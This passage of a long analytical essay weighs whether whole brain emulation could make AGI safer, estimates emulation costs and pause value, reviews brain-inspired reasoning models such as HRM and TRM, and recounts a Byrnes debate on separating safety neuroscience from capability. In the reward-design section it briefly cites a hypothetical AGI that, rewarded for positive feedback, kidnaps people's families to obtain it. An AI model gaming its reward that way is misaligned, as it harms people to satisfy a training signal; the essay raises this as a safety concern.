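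Writers who call emulations "digital people" also argue that emulation could make a ban on AGI easier to maintain. A ban requires everyone to give up cheap digital labour, and anyone who breaks it can gain a lot. If emulated people already did most of that work, the ban would cost less and breaking it would bring a smaller advantage. Governments would also have new reasons to inspect large computers, since a criminal could copy himself onto a server or hold an emulated person captive on one. The same inspections could uncover banned AI projects.

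But emulated workers could also speed up other AGI. They would make the economy grow faster, and companies could assign some of them to AI research. Many employers would still want AI, because an emulated person may refuse a task or ask for time off. Eth draws on Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which predicts that most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. It also predicts much fiercer economic competition, which Eth accepts could lead companies to neglect safety. So emulation would delay other AGI only if governments imposed and enforced a ban.

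### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom discussed this plan in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a reading group's summary of the relevant section, he thought emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence safer. But he thought a second transition might follow, to AI that was not based on a brain and could become more powerful than any emulation. He found the combined effect unclear.

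Let *r*₀ be the chance of disaster if people build AGI without emulations, *r*₁ the chance of disaster from emulation itself, and *r*₂ the chance of disaster from a later AGI that emulations help to build. Emulation first is safer if

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) < *r*₀

Suppose *r*₀ is 20% and *r*₁ is 5%. Then *r*₂ has to be below about 16%, so emulated people would have to reduce the later risk by about a fifth. Eth thinks they could, arguing that if a highly competent team of emulations can't build a safe AGI, biological humans are even less likely to. If a ban on other AGI were permanent, there would be no second transition and only *r*₁ would remain.

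*Superintelligence 27* gives two reasons to think *r*₁ might not be small. First, preserving a person's values might require a more accurate emulation than doing useful work does, so a company could sell an emulated accountant who had lost the original person's kindness. Second, people are often not very nice to begin with.

### The objection from coupled technologies

Bostrom's main objection is that work on emulation tends to advance brain-like AGI, and vice versa. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that efforts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" (AI that borrows the brain's design) before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. The 2026 argument about partial emulations is a more detailed version of the same worry.

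Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-like AGI is the most dangerous of the three kinds. It would be messy like a brain, which would make it harder to align than a clean design, and it would not come with a person's values. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls as AGI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply near a full copy. A project that aims for a full copy but stops early could therefore produce the most dangerous kind of AGI.

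He therefore supports speeding up emulation only on a condition. The work has to make emulation more likely to come first without making brain-like AGI more likely to. An example with invented numbers shows why. Say the total risk of disaster is 10% if emulation comes first, 20% if AGI designed from scratch does, and 40% if brain-like AGI does. A research programme adds two percentage points to emulation's chance of coming first and one point to brain-like AGI's, and takes all three from AGI designed from scratch. The change in total risk is

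0.02 × (10% − 20%) + 0.01 × (40% − 20%) = 0

With these numbers, the programme does good only if it helps emulation more than twice as much as it helps brain-like AGI. Eth's condition is stricter because it requires that the programme not help brain-like AGI at all.

### Which research would favour emulation

Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes, which do not exist yet and would measure activity inside the cells of a living brain. He argues that emulation needs them because brain cells process a lot of information internally as well as through signals to each other, and a scan of a dead brain shows structure but no activity. Brain-like AGI could probably do without the probes, since engineers who know the general principles can fill the gaps with their own algorithms.

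Eth admits that probes would also help brain-like AGI overtake AGI designed from scratch. He thinks this matters less, because emulation and brain-like AGI are similar technologies and will probably arrive close together. Suppose brain-like AGI would otherwise arrive in 2045, emulation in 2047 and AGI designed from scratch in 2060. If probes bring emulation forward by five years and brain-like AGI by two, emulation comes first, in 2042. But if AGI designed from scratch arrives in 2030, it comes first with or without the probes.

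The weak point is the claim that emulation and brain-like AGI would arrive close together. Eth says that emulation needs a mass of detail while brain-like AGI needs only the principles, which suggests that brain-like AGI could come many years earlier. Probes might also widen the gap. If they could track changing connections in a living brain, they would help reveal how the brain learns, which developers of brain-like AGI want to know more than almost anything else.

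Other supporters of emulation would speed up scanning, not the modelling of neurons. Emulation needs both, but a scan alone gives an AI developer a wiring diagram without the rules that make it work. This approach is nearly the opposite of Eth's proposal because it favours structure over activity, and it fits better with Byrnes's enthusiasm for certain brain maps.

Scanning could still help AI companies if they trained networks directly on brain data. Participants in the 2023 dialogue discussed training a large model to predict neural activity, much as language models predict text. One participant suspected that a model the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 would be big enough, but that there weren't enough good recordings of living brains. The same participant worried that the resulting model would be powerful but not aligned. Recordings therefore look riskier than static brain maps, although a company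 might combine the two.

The dialogue also mentions the reply that AGI may now be so close that the coupling objection no longer matters. If other companies will build AGI within a few years anyway, a hint from emulation research can hardly make things worse. But emulation would then almost certainly arrive too late to come before other AGI, so the plan would lose most of its benefit. It would work only if something held other AGI back for long enough.

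### What an emulation would cost to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations would do little to reduce the risk from AI even if they worked, partly because they would be so expensive. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and a computer has to keep their states in memory. The essay's central estimate is that this takes about two petabytes, assuming engineers can leave out many of the weakest synapses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need roughly 20,000 of them. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $40,000 an hour. The full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

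According to the essay, emulations would also be much slower than Eth hoped. The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. Computing the neurons takes about 11 of these, leaving nine for the synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, each step could take only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. During a one-year pause, an emulated researcher could do five years of thinking at five times human speed, compared with 1,000 years at Hanson's figure of 1,000 times.

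| Comparison | The essay's estimate |
|---|---|
| An hour of a senior professional's time | About $200 |
| An hour's worth of thinking by an emulation | $8,000 to $40,000 |
| Copies of a leading AI model that could run on one emulation's chips | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| Emulations that could run on all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 | About 2,000 |

At these prices, emulated people could not fill AI's economic role, so they would do little to reduce the cost of banning other AGI. A small team of emulations for alignment research would be more affordable. Running a hundred of them continuously for a year would cost about $35 billion, which a government could pay if it thought the world's survival depended on them. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 500 people working around the clock, who would cost less than $1 billion at $200 an hour. The emulations would be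 worth the extra cost only if the work had to be done in sequence and time was very short.

But prices will fall. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an hour of emulation would cost about $20 by 2048, roughly when Schons guesses the first human emulation might exist. The essay's answer is that AI designed for the work will always be cheaper than a copied brain. That is probably true, but it matters less if governments have banned the AI. The cost argument is strong if AGI arrives soon and emulation follows within a year or two, but much weaker if current methods stall for two decades.

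Engineers might also reduce the computation needed by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. According to the essay, this could work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how their beliefs develop over months. Producing the training data might mean running an emulated person through years of experience, which raises moral problems.

### Whether anyone could trust one

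Scanning would kill the original person, and the copy might not think as that person did. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people feel or learn, so modest errors in the rules for how neurons change could have similar effects. According to the essay, the result could well be someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". The essay adds that even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model.

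A participant in the 2023 dialogue replied that people roughly understand how human minds work and can usually recognise how they go wrong. This applies to an emulation that works as a brain does, but not to one that is only "humanish", similar on the surface but different underneath. Researchers could test whether the emulation's responses have the same causes as those of a living brain. The dialogue also raises the possibility that an early emulation would resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Such a person might answer questions well but could not carry out a weeks-long research project.

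### What a head start is worth during a pause

The essay predicts that AGI will come before emulation, which reverses the original plan of using emulations to make a ban on other AGI easier to maintain. The ban would instead have to come first and hold until someone builds emulations. The essay considers how much a $100 million emulation project, carried out before AGI, would help in that situation.

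The essay first estimates that if AGI is ten years away, all emulation research done before then would save about two months afterwards, because AI would quickly redo most of that work. A $100 million project would be about 15% of that research, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days.

Now suppose that governments pause AI development, that the pause has a constant risk *h* of collapsing per month, and that building an emulation takes *T* = 12 months. Finishing Δ = 0.3 months sooner makes a difference only if the pause collapses during those nine days. The chance of that is approximately

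*V* = *h*Δ × *e*^(−*hT*)

where *e*^(−*hT*) is the chance that the pause lasts twelve months and *h*Δ is the chance that it collapses in a nine-day period. A very stable pause would have lasted anyway, and a very unstable one would have collapsed long before. The project helps most when *h* = 1/*T*, which means that the pause lasts twelve months on average:

*V* = Δ/(*eT*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

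The same formula gives these results for other pauses.

| Average length of the pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing nine days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2 percentage points |

The essay settles on 0.3% as a more realistic gain than the maximum. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that politics would allow a pause if they were, and a reduction in catastrophic risk of ten percentage points if they arrived in time. Multiplying these gives

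0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million.

The two 10% figures are guesses, and they affect the result a great deal. Raising both to 50% would make the result 25 times as large. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* might give a high figure for the usefulness of a finished emulation.

The nine-day estimate is just as important, and it depends on the assumption that almost nobody can work out the rules by which neurons change until AI is close to AGI. Yet the same essay says the necessary experiments might cost only about $100 million in a favourable case. It also says this step would otherwise take at least three months after AGI. If the average pause lasts a year, saving those three months would add about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Even a one-in-ten chance of saving three months would be worth slightly more than saving nine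 days for certain.

The calculation also treats the risk of collapse as fixed, but the main claim of the emulation-first plan's supporters is that the prospect of emulations would make a pause easier to keep. Suppose visible progress on emulation raised the average length of the pause from 12 months to 13. Even this small change would raise the chance that the pause lasted the necessary year from 37% to about 40%, roughly three times the gain from the entire nine-day head start. Nobody knows whether politicians would respond in this way, and the high running costs of emulations make it less likely.

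The essay estimates that a $10 million project would save half as much time as a $100 million one, which makes the smaller project look better and possibly worth funding. This estimate counts only lower risk during the transition to AGI. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons makes a scientific case for emulations that doesn't depend on a pause, arguing that researchers could manipulate them as easily as other computer models while keeping much of the realism of a living brain.

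### Other ways neuroscience might slow AGI

Brain research could also delay AGI by drawing money and people away from methods that work. If a talented engineer leaves a leading AI company to look for the algorithm of the cortex and never finds it, the company loses several years of that person's work. A persuasive but mistaken theory of the brain could send many engineers in the wrong direction.

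There is very little evidence that brain emulation has delayed or replaced other kinds of AGI on a scale that matters. Astera's two programmes cost at most about 0.16% of what the AI industry spends on research. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to mainstream AI, and progress is proportional to spending, the programmes would delay AGI by about 14 hours for each year they ran. The true effect is probably smaller, because much of the money might never have gone to mainstream AI, and some of the research may help it.

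## Does AI still lack something that the brain could teach it?

Brain research can bring AGI closer only if AI lacks something the brain has and engineers can't supply it or get around it on their own. People who think something is missing usually point to four differences. The brain learns from much less data than an AI model, keeps learning throughout life and runs on about 20 watts, and human societies have worked out things that nobody had written down for them to copy.

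### The case that something is missing

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone why language models that have read far more than any person still have only a fraction of human abilities. Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what a learning system is scored on. Developers usually train a language model on one simple score, its success at predicting the next piece of text. Evolution may have given the brain many scores, each for a particular region and some active only at a certain stage of development, which together would work like a curriculum.

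This idea is also consistent with the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes of data, and only a small part of it concerns the brain, so the genome can't store much ready-made knowledge. But a rule for a reward might need no more than a line of computer code, and a thousand such rules would fit easily.

Marblestone also wonders whether the cortex predicts more flexibly than a language model does. A language model predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. The cortex may be able to predict any part of what it receives from any other part, so a person might picture a broken plate after hearing a crash, or expect a crash after seeing a plate slip. The brain could also use this ability to plan, by assuming that things have turned out well and inferring what it must have done to get there. Patel asked whether developers could give a model the same ability by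 training it to predict every part of its data from every other part. Marblestone answered, "that may be the way". He doesn't know whether the brain also uses a learning algorithm that AI lacks.

Marblestone points out that the brain saves energy because neurons are slow, low-voltage switches and because it keeps memory and computation in the same place. Neurons are also random. If the brain reasons by trying out many possible explanations, this randomness supplies the guesses, whereas a computer has to use energy to generate them. But Marblestone expects chip companies to bring memory closer to computation and lower their chips' voltages, which would narrow the energy gap between computers and the brain without any new discovery about the brain.

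In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that billions of today's language models could not develop language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch, as billions of humans did over thousands of years. He argues that the models rely on imitating people, which keeps them from figuring things out far beyond what people already know.

Marblestone is less sure. He told Patel that he wasn't making a strong claim that language models can't reach AGI, and that he hadn't worked on AI since they took off. He has doubts partly because they are "weirdly different" from the brain. That difference is a reason to be uncertain about how far they can go, but it is weak evidence of a limit.

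### Which gaps have narrowed

The gap in discovery has narrowed most. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and found new results in theoretical computer science and cryptography. Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the systems can't have copied them. Byrnes's claim about figuring things out now needs at least a large exception.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for AI. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for being right rather than for sounding like a mathematician. Someone who starts a company or a new branch of biology may wait years to learn whether the idea was good. Byrnes could still defend the narrower claim that AI will struggle where nobody can easily tell success from failure.

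His example of inventing language is less relevant to when AGI will arrive. No single human could invent language either, and an AI system doesn't have to, because it starts with what people have already written. It only needs to add to human knowledge, as a scientist does.

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but building Byrnes's billion-dollar company would take years. Continual learning is harder to judge from such results, because a system can prove a theorem without changing its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Its developers can later train a new model on what it did, but until then it has to rely on notes, which may not hold all the skill a job needs.

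Some of the most useful evidence about data and energy comes from small experimental systems. One is especially helpful because its makers based its design on the brain and other researchers then analyzed its components.

### A model with two speeds

Wang, Li and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. The model, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), uses three ideas from neuroscience: higher areas of the cortex guide lower ones, the higher areas work more slowly, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first answer.

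HRM has a fast module for detailed work and a slow module for planning. Write *x* for the puzzle, *z*_L for the state of the fast module and *z*_H for the state of the slow one. The fast module repeats

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*)

several times while the slow state stays fixed. Then the slow module updates once, using what the fast one has produced:

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L)

After a few such cycles, HRM reads an answer from the slow state. An outer loop then feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times.

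Sapient tested HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, with only 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to real brains. They measured how many independent directions a module's activity varies in, using the participation ratio

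PR = (Σ*λᵢ*)² / Σ*λᵢ*²

where each *λᵢ* is the amount of variation in one direction. If all the variation lies in one direction, PR is 1, and if it spreads evenly over 90, PR is 90. The trained slow module scored about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. Before training, HRM's two modules scored almost the same. The researchers stress that this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the resemblance helps HRM solve puzzles.

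### Taking the model apart

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on puzzles that are not public. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

The team next replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Even without tuning for the task, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the gap.

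The outer loop mattered much more. One extra attempt raised the score by 13 points, and eight attempts instead of one doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A model that trained with 16 attempts but had only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a model that trained with only one attempt.

The loop was one of three ideas in HRM that came from the brain, so neuroscience may have encouraged Sapient to use it. But AI developers did not need neuroscience to find the loop. Engineers had already built looping transformers that learned when to stop, and ARC Prize notes how similar HRM is to one of these, the Universal Transformer.

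A test at MIT gave a similar result. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The new model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. All three work at a centre that studies brains and minds, so they had no obvious reason to want the brain analogy to fail.

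HRM is also a weaker example of learning from little data than it first appears. Its training data includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, in many rotated, reflected and recoloured versions. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,988 original pairs of grids and about 3.6 million after these changes, or roughly 900 versions of each pair. It also finds that the usual parameter count leaves out about 449 million numbers that store what the model has learned about individual puzzles.

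In one respect, HRM is further from human learning than the language models it beat. During the test, it receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training. A person can read three examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and solve the fourth, and a language model can at least try.

### A smaller model without the brain

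In *Less is More*, Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's loop but replaces its two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. *Less is More* explains the two states without mentioning the brain. The slow state is the current answer, and the fast state is the working that leads to the next one.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
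| Parameters in the network | 27 million | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Very hard Sudoku puzzles | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed TRM one feature at a time and measured the effect on its Sudoku score. The score fell most, from 87.4% to 56.5%, when TRM learned from its mistakes as HRM does, by tracing each error back through only the last two steps of its reasoning instead of a whole cycle of seven. Wang and colleagues, who built HRM, had defended this shortcut partly as more like the brain, arguing that a brain is unlikely to store a full record of its own activity.

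Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered its score to 82.4%. But it did better with two states than with one (71.9%) or seven (77.6%), so keeping two kinds of information apart was useful even without a biological explanation.

### Whether two speeds help

Researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to find out why. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tested HRM against similarly sized networks on Sudoku. Networks that kept refining an answer did far better than those that made a single pass, but a looping transformer with only one state slightly outperformed HRM at solving whole puzzles.

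They also swapped HRM's states between puzzles partway through its reasoning. The slow state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast state held it in mazes. Giving HRM the fast state from a different maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth attempt onwards, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the last attempt. If the slow module did the planning and the fast one supported it, the plan should be in the slow state for both puzzles.

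Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a different use for two speeds. They put everything into one state of 512 numbers and let each number change at its own rate. If *s* is one of these numbers, *o* is the network's latest output for it and *a* is its rate, then each step makes the change

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *ao*

The fastest number has *a* = 1 and keeps only the latest output. The slowest has *a* = 1/49, so after 30 more steps it still has about 54%, or (48/49)³⁰, of what an output first added to it. The model computes its answer only from the slower half of the numbers.

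This model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku, matched it on mazes, and scored 5.4 points above TRM's published result on ARC-AGI-1. A single-state model without the different speeds solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52% to 57% of new ones. Glass and colleagues conclude that slow channels keep the network from memorising, because a passing guess can't immediately affect the answer.

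One of the ideas HRM took from the brain has survived, but the explanation for why it helps has changed. HRM's makers thought slow areas helped by guiding fast ones, while the newer explanation doesn't involve guidance. Engineers had also been building networks with several speeds long before HRM. The gain therefore seems to come from good engineering that happens to resemble biology.

### From puzzles to language

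A method for solving Sudoku won't have much effect on the date of AGI unless it also works on broader tasks. Sapient tried HRM on language. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with one billion parameters, trained on 40 billion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words). It performed about as well as several open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, most of which were trained on trillions.

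Training HRM-Text took 46 hours on 16 chips and cost about $1,472. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used about 515 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a human brain uses in three years. That is surprisingly little, but some of the training text was synthetic, meaning that other AI models had written it. HRM-Text therefore benefited from the training of those models, which took far more energy and data and isn't included in these figures.

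Sapient made two other changes. Most language models learn to predict everything in their training text, whereas HRM-Text learns to predict only the answer to a question. It can also read the whole question at once, so it can use later words when processing earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested each change on both HRM and an ordinary transformer, with equal computing power. The table shows the simple average of their eight benchmark scores.

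| What the model does | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts all the text | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Predicts only the answer | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Predicts only the answer and reads the whole question at once | 65.3 | 73.4 |

The full set of changes adds 31.5 points. A transformer trained with the new method gains 23.4 of those points without any of HRM's design. The design accounts for 26% of the total gain if it is added last and 30% if it is added first.

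Only part of that share comes from the two speeds. On a reading test called DROP, HRM scored 82.2 and a transformer of the same size scored 75.3. RINS, another design that reuses its layers in a loop, scored 79.9, about two-thirds of the way from the transformer to HRM, which leaves a modest advantage for HRM's particular arrangement. In *HRM Text 1B*, its description of the released model, Sapient also warns that the model's ability to follow instructions is "uneven and below an instruction-tuned model of comparable size".

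HRM-Text still needed a lot of data by human standards. In the BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. HRM-Text was trained on about 300 times as much text.

Many entrants in the first BabyLM contest tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and moving on to harder material. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that these attempts were largely unsuccessful and that the best results came from an improved transformer. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu, Mueller and colleagues found that no entry in the track for learning from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. They also found that entries that used more computing power tended to do better.

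The winner of the second contest learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Engineers had used both methods for years, and combining them is a small step towards the flexible prediction that Marblestone thinks the cortex may do. If other human advantages are this easy to approximate, developers will have less need to find out how the brain achieves them.

### What these tests cannot show

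Results from small experiments may not hold for large systems. TRM beat HRM on puzzles, but when Sapient trained both on language with a billion parameters each, TRM became unstable and did worse. At 0.6 billion parameters, HRM used half the computing power to do about as well as TRM on most tests. Sapient has an interest in that result, but it is plausible. Having two separate networks hurt performance on Sudoku but may still help in a larger model. HRM-Text has one billion parameters, and Sapient has not shown that it stays efficient at larger sizes.

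A test can also be too weak to detect an improvement. Neri and colleagues added a third, intermediate speed to HRM, TRM and a related model, and found no consistent benefit. But they had only one graphics chip for training, and their models solved almost no puzzles with or without the addition. They concluded that the question was still open.

Even a decisive failure would count only against the feature researchers copied, and HRM copied very little of the brain. Both its modules are transformers, and its makers say the two speeds don't correspond to particular brain rhythms. Marblestone told Patel about a more basic objection from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who thinks the concepts people borrow from psychology and AI don't match what the brain does. If Buzsáki is right, a network built from those concepts could fail because its designers misdescribed the brain, and the brain's real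 method would still be unknown.

Success can also be hard to interpret. Marblestone recalls that his friend Joel Dapello put a model of the early visual cortex at the front of an image-recognition network, and that this improved some things. To credit the biology, researchers would have to show that an equally large front end of ordinary design helped less. The experiment on fly vision made such a comparison by randomising the fly's wiring, but few brain-inspired AI projects do.

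Ablations also miss the role of inspiration, because they measure what a part contributes to a finished system, not whether anyone would have built the system without the idea behind that part. TRM does not need the brain analogy, but Jolicoeur-Martineau arrived at TRM by simplifying HRM, and Sapient arrived at HRM by thinking about the cortex. A mistaken analogy can still lead people to a useful design sooner, though here it probably saved little time because looping transformers already existed.

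None of these experiments tested the idea Marblestone considers most promising, which is to train a network on many different scores that switch on at different stages, as he suspects the brain does. HRM and TRM learned mainly from whether their answers matched the correct ones, the kind of simple score he thinks AI relies on too much. A fair test would compare a network trained on many scores that switch on at different stages with an equally well-tuned network trained on only one.

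## Can safety-relevant brain research be kept apart from capability?

If AI still lacks something that researchers could learn from the brain, those studying the brain for safety reasons might end up supplying it. Steven Byrnes thinks they can mostly avoid this by working on rewards and leaving the cortex's learning algorithm alone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expresses much more doubt, and Byrnes and its author argued about the question at length in the essay's comments in 2026.

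They agreed with the essay's main claim, that a project to emulate a whole human brain is dangerous. The author couldn't say which kind of research would produce a dangerous capability, only that a successful emulation project would produce one along the way. That reasoning doesn't apply to a project that only maps wiring, and the author leaned slightly toward thinking that mapping alone could do more good than harm.

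Byrnes wanted to ask of each project what people could learn from it and what they could then build. He suggested that he and the author had different plans. Someone who wants to delay AGI as long as possible can oppose everything in AI and neuroscience, and need only decide how strongly. Someone who wants to prepare for AGI by solving alignment has to sort the helpful research from the harmful. The author said the first description was roughly right, but did not oppose neuroscience in general. The author objected to research that clarifies the brain's algorithms and welcomed work that might make people more intelligent.

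### The price of a little alignment

Both want delay and preparation, so the dispute is partly about how much delay to give up for better preparation. The author gave a rough example, apologizing in case it was unfair to Byrnes: shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years.

Let *a* be the amount a project adds to the chance of a good outcome by helping alignment. Let *p* be the chance that it also speeds up AGI, *y* the number of years lost if it does, and *v* the amount that each year of delay adds to the chance of a good outcome. The project is worth doing if

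*a* > *p* × *y* × *v*

In the author's example, *a* is 0.1 percentage points and the project is certain to lose two years, so it isn't worth doing if a year of delay is worth more than 0.05 points. Byrnes thinks side effects from the mapping he favours are unlikely. If *p* were 2%, the expected loss would be 0.04 years, or about two weeks, and the project would be worth doing unless a year of delay was worth more than 2.5 points. Two people who value delay equally could therefore disagree about the project because they estimate *p* differently.

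They also disagree about how long AGI could be delayed. Byrnes argued that stopping AGI for good would require shutting down basic AI research everywhere, and noted that even research that might lead to cheap ways of enriching uranium is still legal everywhere. The author replied that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI for a long time even if they did not last forever.

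### Can safe research reach the problem?

Byrnes divides an AI that learns from rewards into the rule that gives out the rewards and the machinery that learns to earn them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning would spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI.

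Developers can get a very capable system even with badly chosen rewards. For example, a program rewarded for losing at Othello would become superhumanly good at losing. Byrnes concludes that nobody has to work out good rewards before AGI arrives, or ever, so people who want that knowledge have to pursue it deliberately.

The author replied that such work sounded safe and worth somebody's time, but that it would fail, partly because it was safe. The difficulty is reflective stability, a mind's ability to keep its values as it examines and changes itself. The author thought researchers couldn't understand this without understanding the core of how intelligence works, which is the knowledge they would be trying to avoid producing.

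Byrnes thinks this asks too much. Every generation hands the world to the next without knowing what it will decide, and he would be satisfied with an AGI that had a similarly good disposition. The author answered that people can trust their successors' values because those successors are human, but that giving a new kind of mind good values is a different problem.

Byrnes's own work partly supports the author. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes how an AGI's desires could come to fit its reward function too closely. For example, an AGI rewarded for positive feedback might kidnap people's families to get it. One possible remedy is to stop updating some of its desires at some point, but that changes how the system learns rather than what it is rewarded for. To choose which updates to stop, a researcher might need to know quite a lot about how the system learns. Byrnes believes researchers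 already know enough about the brain's algorithms in outline to make progress, so whether safety research can be kept apart from capability depends on how much they can do with only an outline.

### The record of past promises

AI safety researchers have often justified a small advance in capability by promising a large gain in safety. Both writers think the results have been bad, and one added that funders had failed to anticipate them. Some of these tradeoffs are probably worthwhile, but anyone who can't tell which ones should avoid them all.

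Byrnes called this an overreaction and compared it to ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier prophecies didn't come true. He wants speeding up AGI to count heavily against a piece of research, but not to rule it out automatically. He pointed out that almost any work on alignment carries some risk, including a paper the author had co-written on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The author agreed that publishing it had probably been a mistake.

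One of Byrnes's examples arguably supports his opponent. He described a researcher who worked on new, more powerful kinds of AI at a university, completed an AI safety training programme, then resumed the same work at a nonprofit nominally focused on safety. Byrnes thinks this person sincerely expects the work to make AI safer and is completely wrong. If specialists can be so mistaken about their own research, funders have good reason to be sceptical at first. They still need a way to recognise the exceptions, which the opponent's rule of thumb doesn't provide.

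### The cortex in a whole-brain map

Byrnes wrote in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that he hoped researchers would reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner. Yet any map of a whole brain includes the cortex. Under the proposal to map the brains of five mammals, the team would complete its first map of a whole mouse brain a year before concentrating on reward circuits.

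He thinks this would reveal little that AI developers can't already find. There are already many papers on the cortex, the MICrONS data are public, and atlases show which genes are active in every type of cell in the mouse cortex. He also believes the cortex repeats roughly the same design, so a small laboratory could have measured one piece long ago and learned most of what a larger map would show.

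By contrast, Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, which do jobs such as tracking loneliness. He also estimates that specialist laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study first.

The author still expected a published mouse connectome to make partial emulation significantly easier, and wondered whether a human cortex might contain useful ideas that a mouse cortex lacks. Byrnes replied that copying a brain without understanding it is hopelessly impractical. He said that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at full speed if it has to simulate every transistor.

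Marblestone, who co-wrote the five-mammal proposal, hopes for more from the cortical data than Byrnes does. He told Patel that a connectome would put a huge number of constraints on theories of how the brain learns. It might help show whether the brain uses something like backpropagation and whether its learning rules are local or global. He would also like to know whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas.

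Researchers can't answer that last question from a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, because the connections run between distant parts of the brain. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger for the circuits inside a small patch of cortex than for the wiring between areas. If the brain's advantage lies partly in which areas train or predict which others, developers could learn something new from a whole-brain map.

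### If rewards are what make the brain efficient

A more basic problem is that researchers who map the steering subsystem for safety could be mapping what AI lacks. Marblestone suspects that AI research has neglected training signals, a view he also sets out in Asterisk, and the brain may learn from so little data because evolution gave it better ones.

Engineers already know that rewards affect the speed of learning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that a reward given only for success can be hard to learn from, so experts often replace it with one that gives more frequent feedback. They usually find the replacement by trial and error.

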